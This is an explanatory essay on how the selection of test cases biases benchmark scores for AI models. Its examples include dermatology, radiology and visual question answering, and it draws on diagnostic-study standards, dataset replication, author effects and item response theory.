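Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues compared three AI systems with 652 physicians on 1,117 skin lesions. LaGrego's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that each case came with the patient's details, the history of the lesion, at least one ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image, taken through a lighted magnifying lens. The main task was to put each lesion into one of nine diagnostic categories.

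The cases came from TODIV, a platform that *Taking an Online Dermoscopy Test Improves the Practice* (Anriot, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes as a tool for doctors to evaluate themselves. Its images come from the existing records of a group of patients, so the sample was not consecutive, and rare and atypical tumours are probably more common in it than among a clinic's patients. The sample also excludes any lesion that nobody had photographed through a dermatoscope. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) adds that the patients were largely of European ancestry and that darker skin was underrepresented.

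Two of the AI systems were versions of PanDerm, a model presented in *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024). The third was an older neural network. All three are specialized image models, so the results provide little evidence about general-purpose vision-language models.

| Reader | Accuracy, nine categories | Balanced accuracy, benign or malignant | Specificity |
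|---|---|---|---|
| All physicians | 65.9% | 65% | 65% |
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy | 59.1% | – | – |
| Physicians with over 10 years | 74.2% | – | – |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% | 82% | 94% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient data | 66.3% | – | 97% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% | – | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the image-only PanDerm must have had a sensitivity of about 70% (2 × 82 − 94), meaning it missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions. The same calculation gives the physicians a sensitivity of 65%, although Dermatology Times reports that they were more sensitive than the AI. The two physician figures may come from different ways of averaging the readers' results.

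PanDerm's low sensitivity is partly due to the threshold it uses to classify a lesion as malignant. One measure that does not depend on this threshold is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign one. LaGrego reports this as 0.91 for the image-only PanDerm and 0.78 for the physicians' combined judgement. PanDerm could therefore catch more cancers if its users accepted more false alarms.

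The choice of difficult lesions probably lowered the accuracy of both the experts and PanDerm, but not necessarily by the same amount. Dermatology Times describes the rare and atypical tumours as known to challenge clinicians. If these tumours lowered the experts' accuracy more than PanDerm's, the experts' two-point lead would be larger on routine lesions. If they lowered PanDerm's accuracy more, because few rare tumours appeared in its training images, the lead would be smaller or reversed.

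Adding photographs and patient data lowered PanDerm's accuracy by six points, a weakness that a tidier test set might have hidden. McNulty (2026) reports in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* that the researchers think accuracy probably fell because the model had trained on close-ups, while the test photographs were more distant and complex. They also noticed that many of the cancers both versions missed were on the hands and feet, and suggest that public training sets contain too few melanomas from those places.

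### The same models on public photographs and hospital patients

*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison by testing the same five vision-language models on three public collections and on photographs from 5,811 consultations with hospital inpatients at Yale between 2014 and 2023. Each model listed three possible diagnoses, and its answer counted as correct if the list included the reference diagnosis. A language model marked the answers, and its marks agreed closely with dermatologists' marks on a subset. The results for the two best models are below.

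| Cases | Share that are severe | GPT-4.1 | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DermNet | 19.6% | 42.3% | 26.6% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 19.1% | 32.4% | 20.0% |
| SCIN | 18.5% | 48.6% | 39.5% |
| Yale, photographs only | 44.0% | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| Yale, with the referring doctor's note | – | 38.9% | 28.8% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the larger share of severe and complex cases at Yale. Judging by their figures, severity alone seems to explain little of it. On the Yale photographs, GPT-4.1 got 28.6% of the non-severe cases right and 19.5% of the severe ones. If only 19% of the cases had been severe, as in the public collections, it would have scored 0.81 × 28.6 + 0.19 × 19.5 = 26.9%. This is about two points above its actual score, while the gap to the public collections is 8 to 24 points. MedGemma did slightly better on severe cases than on others, so the same adjustment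 would lower its score.

The rest of the gap must come from other differences. Yale's cases included many drug eruptions, and its dermatologists often considered a wide range of diagnoses. The hospital photographs also had uneven lighting, several lesions in one frame and distracting backgrounds. The models may have seen some of the public images in training, which would raise their scores on those collections regardless of the case mix.

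Yale's set also involved some selection. The researchers screened the images for relevance, and members of the dermatology team took some of the photographs, so the quality may be better than in referrals from family doctors. Jiang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks substantially overestimate real-world ability. This is fair for hospital inpatients, but people who photograph a rash at home are a different target population. SCIN is probably closer to that population, since *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) describes it as a collection of crowdsourced cases with ordinary phone pictures, each case reviewed by up to three dermatologists. GPT-4.1 got its highest score on SCIN.

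The referring doctors wrote their notes before the dermatologist gave an opinion, so hindsight could not shape the notes as it can shape a quiz question. Adding the notes raised GPT-4.1's score by 14 points. It scored 46.6% when the doctor had suggested possible diagnoses and 32.2% when the note only described the patient. But of the cases GPT-4.1 had got right from the photographs alone, it got 33% wrong after reading a purely descriptive note and 23% wrong after reading one with suggested diagnoses. Some of those answers might have changed on a second run even without a note.

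GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and the other four models are small, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better on the same patients. The Yale data cannot show whether their performance would also drop less between public photographs and hospital ones.

### Why a sampling rule removes the author's choice

For a consecutive or random sample, researchers select cases by a rule they fix before anyone knows which cases a model will find hard. The expected share of each kind of case in the sample (qₛ in the bias formula) then equals its share of the source (πₛ), and the sampled cases of each kind are, on average, as hard as the others of that kind. Both terms of the bias are therefore zero, leaving only sampling error.

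Taking cases as they arrive guarantees a representative sample only of the clinic and period they come from. A test set of every patient seen at a melanoma clinic in Lyon over one year represents that clinic's patients for that year, but it would be a poor sample of family practice patients in Nairobi. Consecutive cases from one month may also miss seasonal conditions, such as sunburn and insect bites, that a random sample from the whole year would include.

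Testing on cases as they arrive requires large samples when the disease is rare. Suppose that 2% of the lesions in a clinic are melanomas and that a model detects 90% of them. To measure that sensitivity to within five percentage points, researchers need about 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139 melanomas, so they must collect almost 7,000 lesions. For a tumour that accounts for one lesion in a thousand, they would need almost 140,000.

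### Lesions that nobody biopsies

Even a clinic that photographs every lesion will not know the true diagnosis of all of them. A biopsy usually shows whether a suspicious mole is a melanoma, but doctors do not cut out moles that look harmless. Many studies therefore include only lesions that a doctor had already decided to biopsy. The ISIC Archive, a public collection of skin images, has data from a prospective study of a melanoma algorithm. Only patients who had agreed to a biopsy could join that study. *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Large Language Model* (Mijares, Jairath and colleagues, 2025) similarly tested Claude Sonnet 4 and a specialized dermatology model on 68 biopsied lesions from patients at Indiana University clinics.

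This can distort both measures of accuracy. For example, a clinic sees 1,000 lesions, of which 20 are melanomas. Its doctors biopsy the 100 most suspicious lesions and find 16 of the melanomas. The other four look harmless, so the doctors don't biopsy them.

| | Biopsied lesions | Lesions without a biopsy | All lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas the model flags | 15 of 16 | 1 of 4 | 16 of 20 |
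| Sensitivity | 94% | 25% | 80% |
| Harmless lesions the model clears | 42 of 84 | 806 of 896 | 848 of 980 |
| Specificity | 50% | 90% | 87% |

A study of the biopsied lesions would overestimate sensitivity by 14 points, because it leaves out the melanomas that look harmless to doctors and probably to models as well. It would underestimate specificity by 37 points, because it leaves out nearly all the moles that are easy to recognize as benign. Including every biopsied lesion in order of arrival would not correct these errors, because doctors had already selected the lesions when they decided which to biopsy.

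Researchers can reduce the problem by following unbiopsied patients for a year or more to see whether a melanoma appears. A panel of dermatologists can also diagnose the remaining lesions from the images, but the answer key will then include any mistakes the panel makes. A study that uses both methods should report results separately for biopsied and unbiopsied lesions.

### What a positive result means at 2% prevalence

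Prevalence, the share of cases that have the disease, has a large effect on how much a positive result is worth. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If π is the prevalence, the share of positive results that are correct is

0.9π / (0.9π + 0.2(1 − π))

The first column below shows a sample in which half the lesions are melanomas, as in many image collections. The second shows a clinic where 2% are.

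| | Half-and-half sample | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 400 | 10,000 |
| Melanomas flagged | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Harmless lesions flagged | 40 of 200 | 1,960 of 9,800 |
| Positive results that are correct | 180 of 220 (82%) | 180 of 2,140 (8%) |

The model performs equally well in both columns. In the clinic, there are 49 harmless lesions for every melanoma, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real detections. A patient who tests positive probably does not have melanoma, though someone who saw only the benchmark's 82% would expect the opposite.

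PanDerm's higher specificity makes a big difference here. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94%, about 19% of positive results would be correct at 2% prevalence. The figure for a clinic could be higher, because the harmless lesions in the JAMA Dermatology study were probably harder to classify than usual.

### Oversampling rare disease and weighting back

Researchers can avoid testing all 10,000 lesions by including rare cases more often than they occur and then correcting for it, provided they know each case's chance of selection. In the clinic above, they could take all 200 melanomas and a random sample of one in 49 harmless lesions. Each harmless lesion in the sample then counts 49 times, so the 40 false alarms represent 40 × 49 = 1,960. The share of positive results that are correct is then 8%, matching the figure for the full clinic.

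In general, a case with selection probability pᵢ gets a weight of 1/pᵢ. If yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimated accuracy in the clinic is

Σ (yᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ (1/pᵢ)

Using a weighted sample saves a lot of work. A consecutive sample of 400 lesions would contain about eight melanomas, so missing one would change the measured sensitivity by 12.5 points. The weighted sample contains 200 melanomas. However, it has only 200 harmless lesions, which makes the estimated false-alarm rate less precise. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 14% to 26%, so somewhere between 7% and 11% of positive results are correct.

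Weighting a benchmark's results by the share of melanomas in a clinic works only if the images of melanomas and of harmless moles were each selected at random. *Beyond the Surface* tested GPT-4 on 200 dermoscopic images, of which 80 showed common moles, 80 atypical moles and 40 melanomas. GPT-4 labelled 13.75% of the common moles, 48.75% of the atypical moles and 52.5% of the melanomas as melanoma. Its specificity was therefore 68.75%, but half of the harmless moles were atypical by design. If 5% of a clinic's moles were atypical, the specificity there would be about 84.5% at the same error rates. Weighting only by the share of melanomas would not correct this difference.

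Scores also vary a lot between curated collections. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology* reports that ChatGPT-4o detected 96.5% of melanomas in dermoscopic images from a set of melanomas and moles, with a lower specificity. That sensitivity is 44 points higher than in *Beyond the Surface*, but the model versions and prompts also differed, so the case mix may not explain the gap.

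Researchers cannot weight hand-picked cases, like those in Radiology's Last Exam, in this way because each case's chance of being selected is unknown. To use weights, they have to plan the sampling in advance and sort the cases by something in the records, such as the final diagnosis or the referring doctor's degree of suspicion.

Weights that suit one clinic will not suit another with different patients. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for a dermatology model that was moved from telemedicine cases to a new setting, where patients took some of the photographs and clinicians took others.

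### Brain scans from routine care

Radiology departments store a written report with each scan, which makes it easier to sample cases without hand-picking them. Zhao, Rao and colleagues presented Neuro-VL, a vision-language model, in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (November 2026). They trained it on 911,506 head and neck examinations from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and held back another 50,177, most of them for testing.

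The researchers selected the test examinations by date. They held back all examinations from 1 July 2025 onwards and all earlier ones of the same patients, so that nobody appeared in both the training and the test data. This rule does not depend on how difficult a scan is, but it means that just over half of the examinations held back (25,817) are earlier scans of patients who came back. People with brain tumours or multiple sclerosis return more often than people with a single headache, so they are over-represented in the pool. The benchmark avoids this if, as its description suggests, its hospital cases all date from after June 2025.

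The benchmark, NeuroBench, has a total of 10,481 examinations from the hospital and 24 public datasets, so it leaves out at least three quarters of the hospital's test examinations. The date rule protects against selection bias only if the researchers chose the hospital cases at random from those test examinations. A sample balanced by disease, for instance, would overrepresent rare conditions.

For public datasets with lesion outlines, Zhao and colleagues used only examinations in which the lesion was larger than the dataset's median, to make it more visible and the correct answer less ambiguous. Small lesions are presumably harder to find, so this part of NeuroBench understates the difficulty of the task. For the hospital cases, GPT-5 models wrote six-option questions from the radiologists' reports, so the answer key is only as reliable as the reports and the models' reading of them.

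General-purpose models did clearly worse than Neuro-VL. Zhao and colleagues divided the questions into 17 combinations of task and data source. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 trailed by an average of 15.9 points across these combinations, and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 by 16.9. The average weights every combination equally, so it does not describe any hospital's mix of patients. Neuro-VL also had the advantage of training on questions that GPT-5 models had written from the same hospital's reports. This cannot fully explain its lead, because it beat both models on 16 of the 17 combinations, most of which use data from elsewhere.

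Zhao and colleagues also tested models on normal scans, which Radiology's Last Exam left out. They used 320 examinations from public datasets, all of which radiologists had reported as normal. When asked a neutral question, GPT-5.4 did not report significant disease in 87.7% of them, and Neuro-VL did not in 96.1%. GPT-5.4's figure fell to 64.1% when the question assumed that a disease was present, and to 51.4% when the question also named a location. Neuro-VL stayed above 95% in both cases. In a department where 700 of 1,000 brain scans are normal, GPT-5.4's result on the neutral question would mean about 86 false alarms.

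The tests used stored scans and a version of GPT from March 2026. Zhao and colleagues plan a prospective evaluation, in which the model would read scans as patients come in. That would also reveal problems that may not show up in a stored dataset, such as those caused by a new scanner or a change in which patients doctors refer.

### What the standards ask of a test sample

Since 2011, systematic reviewers have used a checklist called QUADAS-2 to assess diagnostic studies. Its criteria for patient selection are that a study enrolled a consecutive or random sample, avoided a case-control design (comparing people known to be ill with a separate healthy group) and avoided inappropriate exclusions. The JAMA Dermatology study would fail the first criterion because the researchers deliberately included difficult lesions. *Beyond the Surface* would do badly on the second as well because it fixed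 the numbers of melanomas and moles in advance. A study restricted to biopsied lesions may meet the first two criteria and still fall short on the third.

STARD-AI is a 2025 guideline for reporting studies of AI diagnosis. It extends an older guideline, STARD, under which authors state whether their participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series. Authors can comply by disclosing that they used a convenience sample, so compliance helps readers judge a sample but does not make it representative.

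The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software, before companies can sell them. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers for test data that represent the patients the device is meant for. In separate guidance on computer-aided detection in radiology, it allows manufacturers to add diseased cases, including especially challenging ones, but warns that this can affect how the doctors reading the scans perform. Doctors who notice that half the scans in a study show cancer may start to suspect it in more of the others, so an unusual case mix can distort the human baseline too.

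Doctors, hospitals and patients who use a general-purpose model do not have to follow QUADAS-2, STARD-AI or the FDA's guidance. QUADAS-2 is for reviewers, and authors must follow STARD-AI only where a journal requires it. The FDA's guidance is not binding even on manufacturers, but the law behind it is, and that law applies to companies that market software for diagnosing disease from images. A developer that sells a general-purpose chatbot without marketing it for that purpose will usually not have to submit it for review. The chatbot may still answer when someone uploads a photograph of a mole, and no rule requires anyone to test it first on a representative sample of moles.

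## Checks on whether a hand-built set is representative

Even without a random sample, a researcher can check a hand-built set for signs of selection bias. The seven cases discussed so far differ in who chose the items, what rule they used, and how much evidence there is about the direction of the bias.

| Case | Who chose the items | Rule | Human baseline | Likely direction | Evidence for the direction |
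|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | Four specialists | Two captions with the same words in a different order | 85.5% | Overstated difficulty, by 0.6 to 2 points for two older models | Good: outsiders tagged all 400 items |
| ClockBench | One designer | Invented faces, easy for people and hard for AI | 90.7% | Possibly overstated | Weak: no test on matched ordinary clocks |
| WorldBench | Annotators | Revise each question until a leading model fails | None | Overstated, at least for the filter models | Good for the direction, none for the size |
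| Radiology's Last Exam (2025) | Two radiologists | Complex cases with one clear diagnosis | 83% | Overstated for abnormal scans | Fair: follows from the rule, but no scores on routine scans |
| ClinEdge | One surgeon | A feature likely to mislead a model | None | Overstated | Fair, for the same reason |
| NEJM Image Challenge | Journal editors | Instructive images with five options | 77.8% (nine physicians, 207 questions) | Understated, by about 15 points for GPT-5 on cases that need the image | Good: scores with and without images |
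| JAMA Dermatology lesions | Researchers, from a self-testing platform for doctors | Difficult lesions included on purpose | 65.9% | Probably overstated | Weak: no scores on a clinic's ordinary lesions |

Six of the seven benchmarks probably make the task look harder than it is. But the seven are not a random sample, so the count doesn't show that benchmarks overstate difficulty more often than they understate it. Public collections of skin photographs, for example, seem to understate the difficulty of diagnosing hospital inpatients.

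Estimates of the size of the bias exist only for Winoground and the NEJM questions. For the other sets, the direction of the bias is inferred from the selection rule.

Item audits, image-free baselines, diversity measures and weighted sampling were each used in one of these cases. Researchers have used several other checks on other datasets.

### Building a test set a second time

Repeating the selection of items is one way to find out how much a score depends on it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ImageNet was the standard test for image classifiers, which label photographs from a fixed list. They searched the same photo site, Flickr, for pictures from about the same years, gave crowd workers the original instructions, and assembled 10,000 new test images.

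Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new test images. The best classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the much older AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images, chance explains only about one point of the drop. Newer classifiers lost slightly less than older ones, which is evidence against the drop being caused by developers tuning their classifiers to the original images, since newer classifiers had more opportunity for this. Accuracy on the new images was roughly 1.11 times accuracy on the original images minus 20.2 points, so a classifier that scored 60% on the original images would lose about 13.6 points and one that scored 80% would lose about 11.4.

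Recht and colleagues measured each image's selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who accept it as an example of its category. At least ten workers saw each candidate image in a grid of 48. They then built three test sets from the same candidates, using different rules for choosing images.

| Rule for choosing images in each category | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
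|---|---|---|
| Match the original images' selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs that most workers accepted, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between them. Keeping only pictures that everyone recognizes can therefore raise scores a great deal, even when every label is correct.

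The first row is puzzling because the new images were slightly easier to recognize by this measure (the original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71), yet classifiers did 12 points worse on them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the workers' votes.

They explain the effect with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one in a thousand of the fair coins will land heads each time. Those coins now have the same record as the first pile, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip. Ten workers' votes on an image are like ten flips. The Flickr candidates included many poor images, some of which got a high vote count by luck. The original images had already passed a screening, so their high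 counts were less often due to luck.

Engstrom and colleagues also give a simple model of the effect's size. If n workers judge each image, a share n/(n + c) of the new set has the intended selection frequencies, and the rest resembles the unscreened candidates. The constant c depends on how the candidates' true selection frequencies are distributed. In one of their examples c is 4, so 29% of the set would resemble the unscreened candidates with ten workers per image, and 9% with forty.

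Forty workers then judged each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder to recognize. Reweighting the new set to match the original's selection frequencies, using the new votes, cut the accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even forty votes contain some noise, and correcting for it reduced the gap to 4.6 points by one method and 3.6 ± 1.5 by another. The remaining gap could come from a real difference between the images or from tuning.

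The same thing happens when benchmark authors keep an item because a model failed it once, as with WorldBench. Anyone who chooses items by a noisy measure of difficulty should measure those items again, with new people or new runs.

A hand-built benchmark would be easy to rebuild in this way. For example, two other radiologists could pick another fifty cases for Radiology's Last Exam from the same submissions, under the same written rules. However, with fifty cases in each set and scores around 30%, the two scores could differ by about 18 points by chance alone, so the comparison would detect only a very large effect.

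Rebuilding a set by the same rule also repeats any bias in the rule. Yin and colleagues criticize ImageNet for devoting about 120 of its 1,000 categories to dog breeds and hardly any to digital images such as web pages. The second ImageNet has the same categories.

### Items by the same author

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines three text datasets written by crowd workers. In one of them, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 science questions, and one person wrote 24% of them. The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to identify the most prolific writers from their questions alone. For the person who wrote 24%, BERT scored 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed questions and false attributions.

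In a second experiment, they trained the model on questions by most of the writers and tested it on questions by five writers left out of training. They did this with five different groups of writers. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was always 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size. On the other two datasets, it fell in half of the comparisons and rose in the other half.

The unseen authors might have written harder questions. To check this with the most productive authors, Geva and colleagues left out one author at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that author's questions into the training data, keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the author's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions. The questions were therefore not too hard for the model once it had trained on examples of the author's writing. Accuracy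 changed little on the third dataset, which had 380 authors and over 400,000 examples.

A general-purpose vision-language model usually hasn't trained on a benchmark's own items, so it has less opportunity to learn an author's style. But authors repeat themselves, and a model that can't handle one of their favourite tricks will fail many of their items together. A hundred items by one author therefore contain less information than a hundred by different authors. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

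design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

m is the number of items per author, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two items by the same author. If ρ is 0, two items by the same author are no more alike than any other two. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

Suppose four authors each write 100 items and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 400 items are equivalent to about 67 independent ones. At a score of 50%, the 95% confidence interval widens from about ±5 points to ±12. The table gives the effective size of a 400-item benchmark for other cases.

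| Authors | Items each | If ρ = 0.01 | If ρ = 0.05 | If ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 80 | 19 | 10 |
| 4 | 100 | 201 | 67 | 37 |
| 40 | 10 | 367 | 276 | 211 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Adding items from the same authors soon stops helping, because with k authors the effective size cannot exceed k/ρ, which is 80 for four authors and a ρ of 0.05. Estimating ρ requires comparing authors, so it is impossible for a benchmark with only one. The uncertainty from having one designer in ClockBench or one surgeon in ClinEdge is therefore unknown, and the usual intervals do not include it.

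A simple test for a benchmark with several authors is to recompute the score with each author's items left out in turn. Suppose a model gets 70%, 68%, 72% and 30% on the items of four authors who wrote 100 each, for an overall score of 60%. Without one of the first three authors the score is 56% or 57%, but without the fourth it is 70%. The standard error calculated from the differences between authors is 10 points, compared with 2.4 if all 400 items are treated as independent. The fourth author's items should then be checked, since they may be ambiguous, wrongly keyed or just harder. The test requires a record of who wrote each item, which is easy to keep.

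Whole benchmarks also have recognizable patterns. Suzuki and Ozawa (2025), in *Resampling Benchmark for Efficient Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a simple classifier to identify which of 16 multiple-choice benchmarks an item came from. Given the image and question, it was right 79% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. For 11 benchmarks with open-ended answers, it was right 98% of the time.

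Suzuki and Ozawa attribute the classifier's ability to tell benchmarks apart mainly to selection bias. Much of that bias is intentional, since a benchmark about charts consists of charts. But the classifier also easily separated two benchmarks that both test reading text in images. The same method could compare a benchmark's items with questions from real users. If a classifier could not tell the two apart, they would at least be similar in the features it uses.

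### Comparing items with real questions

VizWiz is one of the earliest collections that allow such a comparison. Its questions come from a phone app, released in 2011, that let blind people take a photograph and ask about it aloud. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) contrasts it with 14 earlier datasets, whose questions came from crowd workers, research staff or computer programs. In those datasets the pictures were usually clear and the questions had answers. In VizWiz many pictures are blurred or badly framed, the most common question is "What is this?", and people cannot answer 28.6% of the questions from the picture.

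Models trained on VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions typed by crowd workers, scored only 13% to 15% on VizWiz, while people scored 75%. The models could give only 3,000 different answers, which included just 824 of the 3,000 most common answers in VizWiz, so they would have gotten many questions wrong whatever the image showed.

After further training on VizWiz questions, the accuracy of one of the models rose from 14.5% to 46.9%. Unanswerable questions made up 34.6% of the questions in this comparison, and the model's accuracy on them rose from 7% to 77%, which accounts for about 24 of the 32 points gained (0.346 × 70). The models are long out of date, but the result still shows how much leaving unanswerable questions out of a dataset can change the task.

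Models trained on VizWiz scored only 22% to 32% on the older VQA 2.0, so VizWiz is not simply a harder version of that test. It is also an incomplete record of what blind people ask. Users agreed to share 48,169 questions, of which 31,173 were published. Gurari and colleagues removed 7,477 because the recording had no usable question, and reviewers removed another 7,319, mostly to protect privacy. Letters and bank statements were among the reasons for removal, so the set probably has too few questions about documents.

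Wording alone can change a model's score. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) used 653 questions with images from Korean online forums, where people write things like "How do I remove this?" GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to spell out what the person meant, and three people reviewed the rewrites. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% on the original questions to 57.6% on the explicit ones, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. Benchmarks with carefully worded questions may therefore understate the difficulty of answering ordinary users.

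Clearer wording accounts for only part of the gain, because the new versions also describe what is in the picture and sometimes name the product or video game, which the model would otherwise have had to recognize. The 653 questions were selected from 86,052 by several filters, one of which removed questions that three older models answered well, so the 48.0% is not an estimate of how GPT-5 does on forum questions in general.

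Larger logs show what people ask but usually have no answer key. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) contains 230,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a free website where visitors try out and compare models. Most of the questions required reading text in the image, and many were homework. The users probably work mostly in science and technology. Those who chose a particular model asked more about homework and diagrams, while those who compared two anonymous models asked for more captions, jokes and stories.

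Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026), in *From Images to Tasks*, compared a log directly with benchmarks. They identified the abilities required in each of 42,617 sessions in which people uploaded images to Microsoft's Copilot in August and September 2024. They did the same for 866 tasks drawn from a collection of 253 benchmark papers. For each pair of abilities, they divided the pair's share of the benchmark tasks by its share of the sessions. This ratio is qₛ/πₛ in the bias formula.

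| Abilities | Share of sessions | Share of benchmark tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition and reasoning | 8.1% | 25.2% | 3.12 |
| Recognition and reading text | 2.3% | 4.6% | 2.00 |
| Recognition and data analysis | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.39 |
| Knowledge and writing | 8.4% | 1.8% | 0.22 |
| Recognition and writing code | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0.09 |

Benchmarks mostly test whether a model can give a short, fixed answer about an image. Users often want something longer, such as a report based on a document or a working web page based on a sketch. The matching benchmark tasks that Ye and colleagues give as examples require at most a brief explanation or a small edit to existing code.

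The ratios do not show whether benchmark scores are too high or too low, because that also depends on how accurate models are on each task. If models are worse at writing code from a screenshot than at the tasks benchmarks favour, benchmarks understate the difficulty of what users want. The labels are also approximate, because GPT-4o mini assigned them from summaries of at most 50 words. People who checked 200 sessions largely agreed with its labels.

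Logs have selection bias too. They record what people asked 2024 models to do, given what they knew or guessed those models could do. A doctor who tried a few CT scans, got useless answers and gave up would hardly appear in the log, even if reading CT scans is what the doctor most wants from a model.

### Quotas from surveys of practice

Professional licensing exams have the same sampling problem as benchmarks, because a few hundred questions have to represent a whole occupation. Exam boards usually begin with a survey. The organization behind NCLEX, the US licensing exam for nurses, regularly asks newly licensed nurses how often they perform each activity on a long list and how important it is. Experts use the results to set the percentage of questions for each area, so question writers choose only the individual questions within each area.

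A hypothetical radiology benchmark could likewise set each task's quota in proportion to the task's frequency multiplied by its importance.

| Task | Share of scans | Importance | Items out of 150 | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a normal scan | 70% | 1 | 70 | 90% |
| Diagnose a common condition | 25% | 2 | 50 | 80% |
| Diagnose a rare, dangerous condition | 5% | 6 | 30 | 30% |

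The model gets 63 + 40 + 9 = 112 items right, a score of 75%. Its accuracy on ordinary scans would be 0.7 × 90 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.05 × 30 = 84.5%, provided the items are typical of their task. The exam deliberately gives extra weight to dangerous conditions, but anyone can reweight the score to everyday proportions because the shares are known.

If radiologists had been surveyed about their most common tasks, they would surely have named recognizing normal scans, and Radiology's Last Exam would probably have included some.

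Quotas do not control which examples an author chooses within a task, so all thirty could still be the faintest ones. An exam for people also leaves out skills that every candidate has. It does not need to test whether a doctor can tell which of two scans is on the left, but some models may get this wrong. A benchmark that copies the quotas of a human exam will therefore miss some errors that only models make.

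Usage records can replace the survey where they exist. *SnapBench* (2026), a test of image search, took 1,150 images from six categories, such as food and landmarks, in the same proportions as real queries to a working search service. But it included only images whose main object was identifiable, so the set can match the service's mix of categories and still have too few bad photographs.

### Estimating difficulty from models' answers

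Exam boards also use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of the people who answer them at the same time. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) gives the standard formula, with models in place of people:

P(model i gets item j right) = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

In this formula, θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the item's difficulty, and aⱼ is the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If the model's ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% for a discrimination of 1 and 88% for a discrimination of 2.

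A program finds the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. It can then compare models that answered different items, if the sets of items overlap enough. It can also help find errors in the answer key. If strong models fail an item more often than weak ones do, the item's discrimination is negative and its key may be wrong.

Basic item response theory uses only the record of right and wrong answers, not the questions or images. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) extends it by splitting ability and difficulty into parts for the image alone, the text alone and the two combined. This helps identify items that require both, in more detail than an image-free baseline does.

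Difficulty estimates need answers from many models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *VLM4Bio* page has results for 1,242 species-identification questions from a single model, which got 37.6% right. With one model, every question has a success rate of 0% or 100%, so the data can't show which of the failed questions is hardest. Even with seven AI systems, ClinEdge has 11 cases that all of them failed and one that all of them passed. The standard fit can't give these 12 cases a finite difficulty, and they include the most interesting cases in the set.

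Testing more models would not reveal which items are missing. If Radiology's Last Exam had left out 1,000 easy scans, no model would have been tested on them, and the estimates would be the same as if the scans had never existed. The method also can't show that a whole set is hard, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the differences θᵢ − bⱼ unchanged. A set of fifty obscure scans and a set of fifty obvious ones could therefore both have an estimated average difficulty of zero. To put the two sets on one scale, researchers need models tested on both or items that appear in both.

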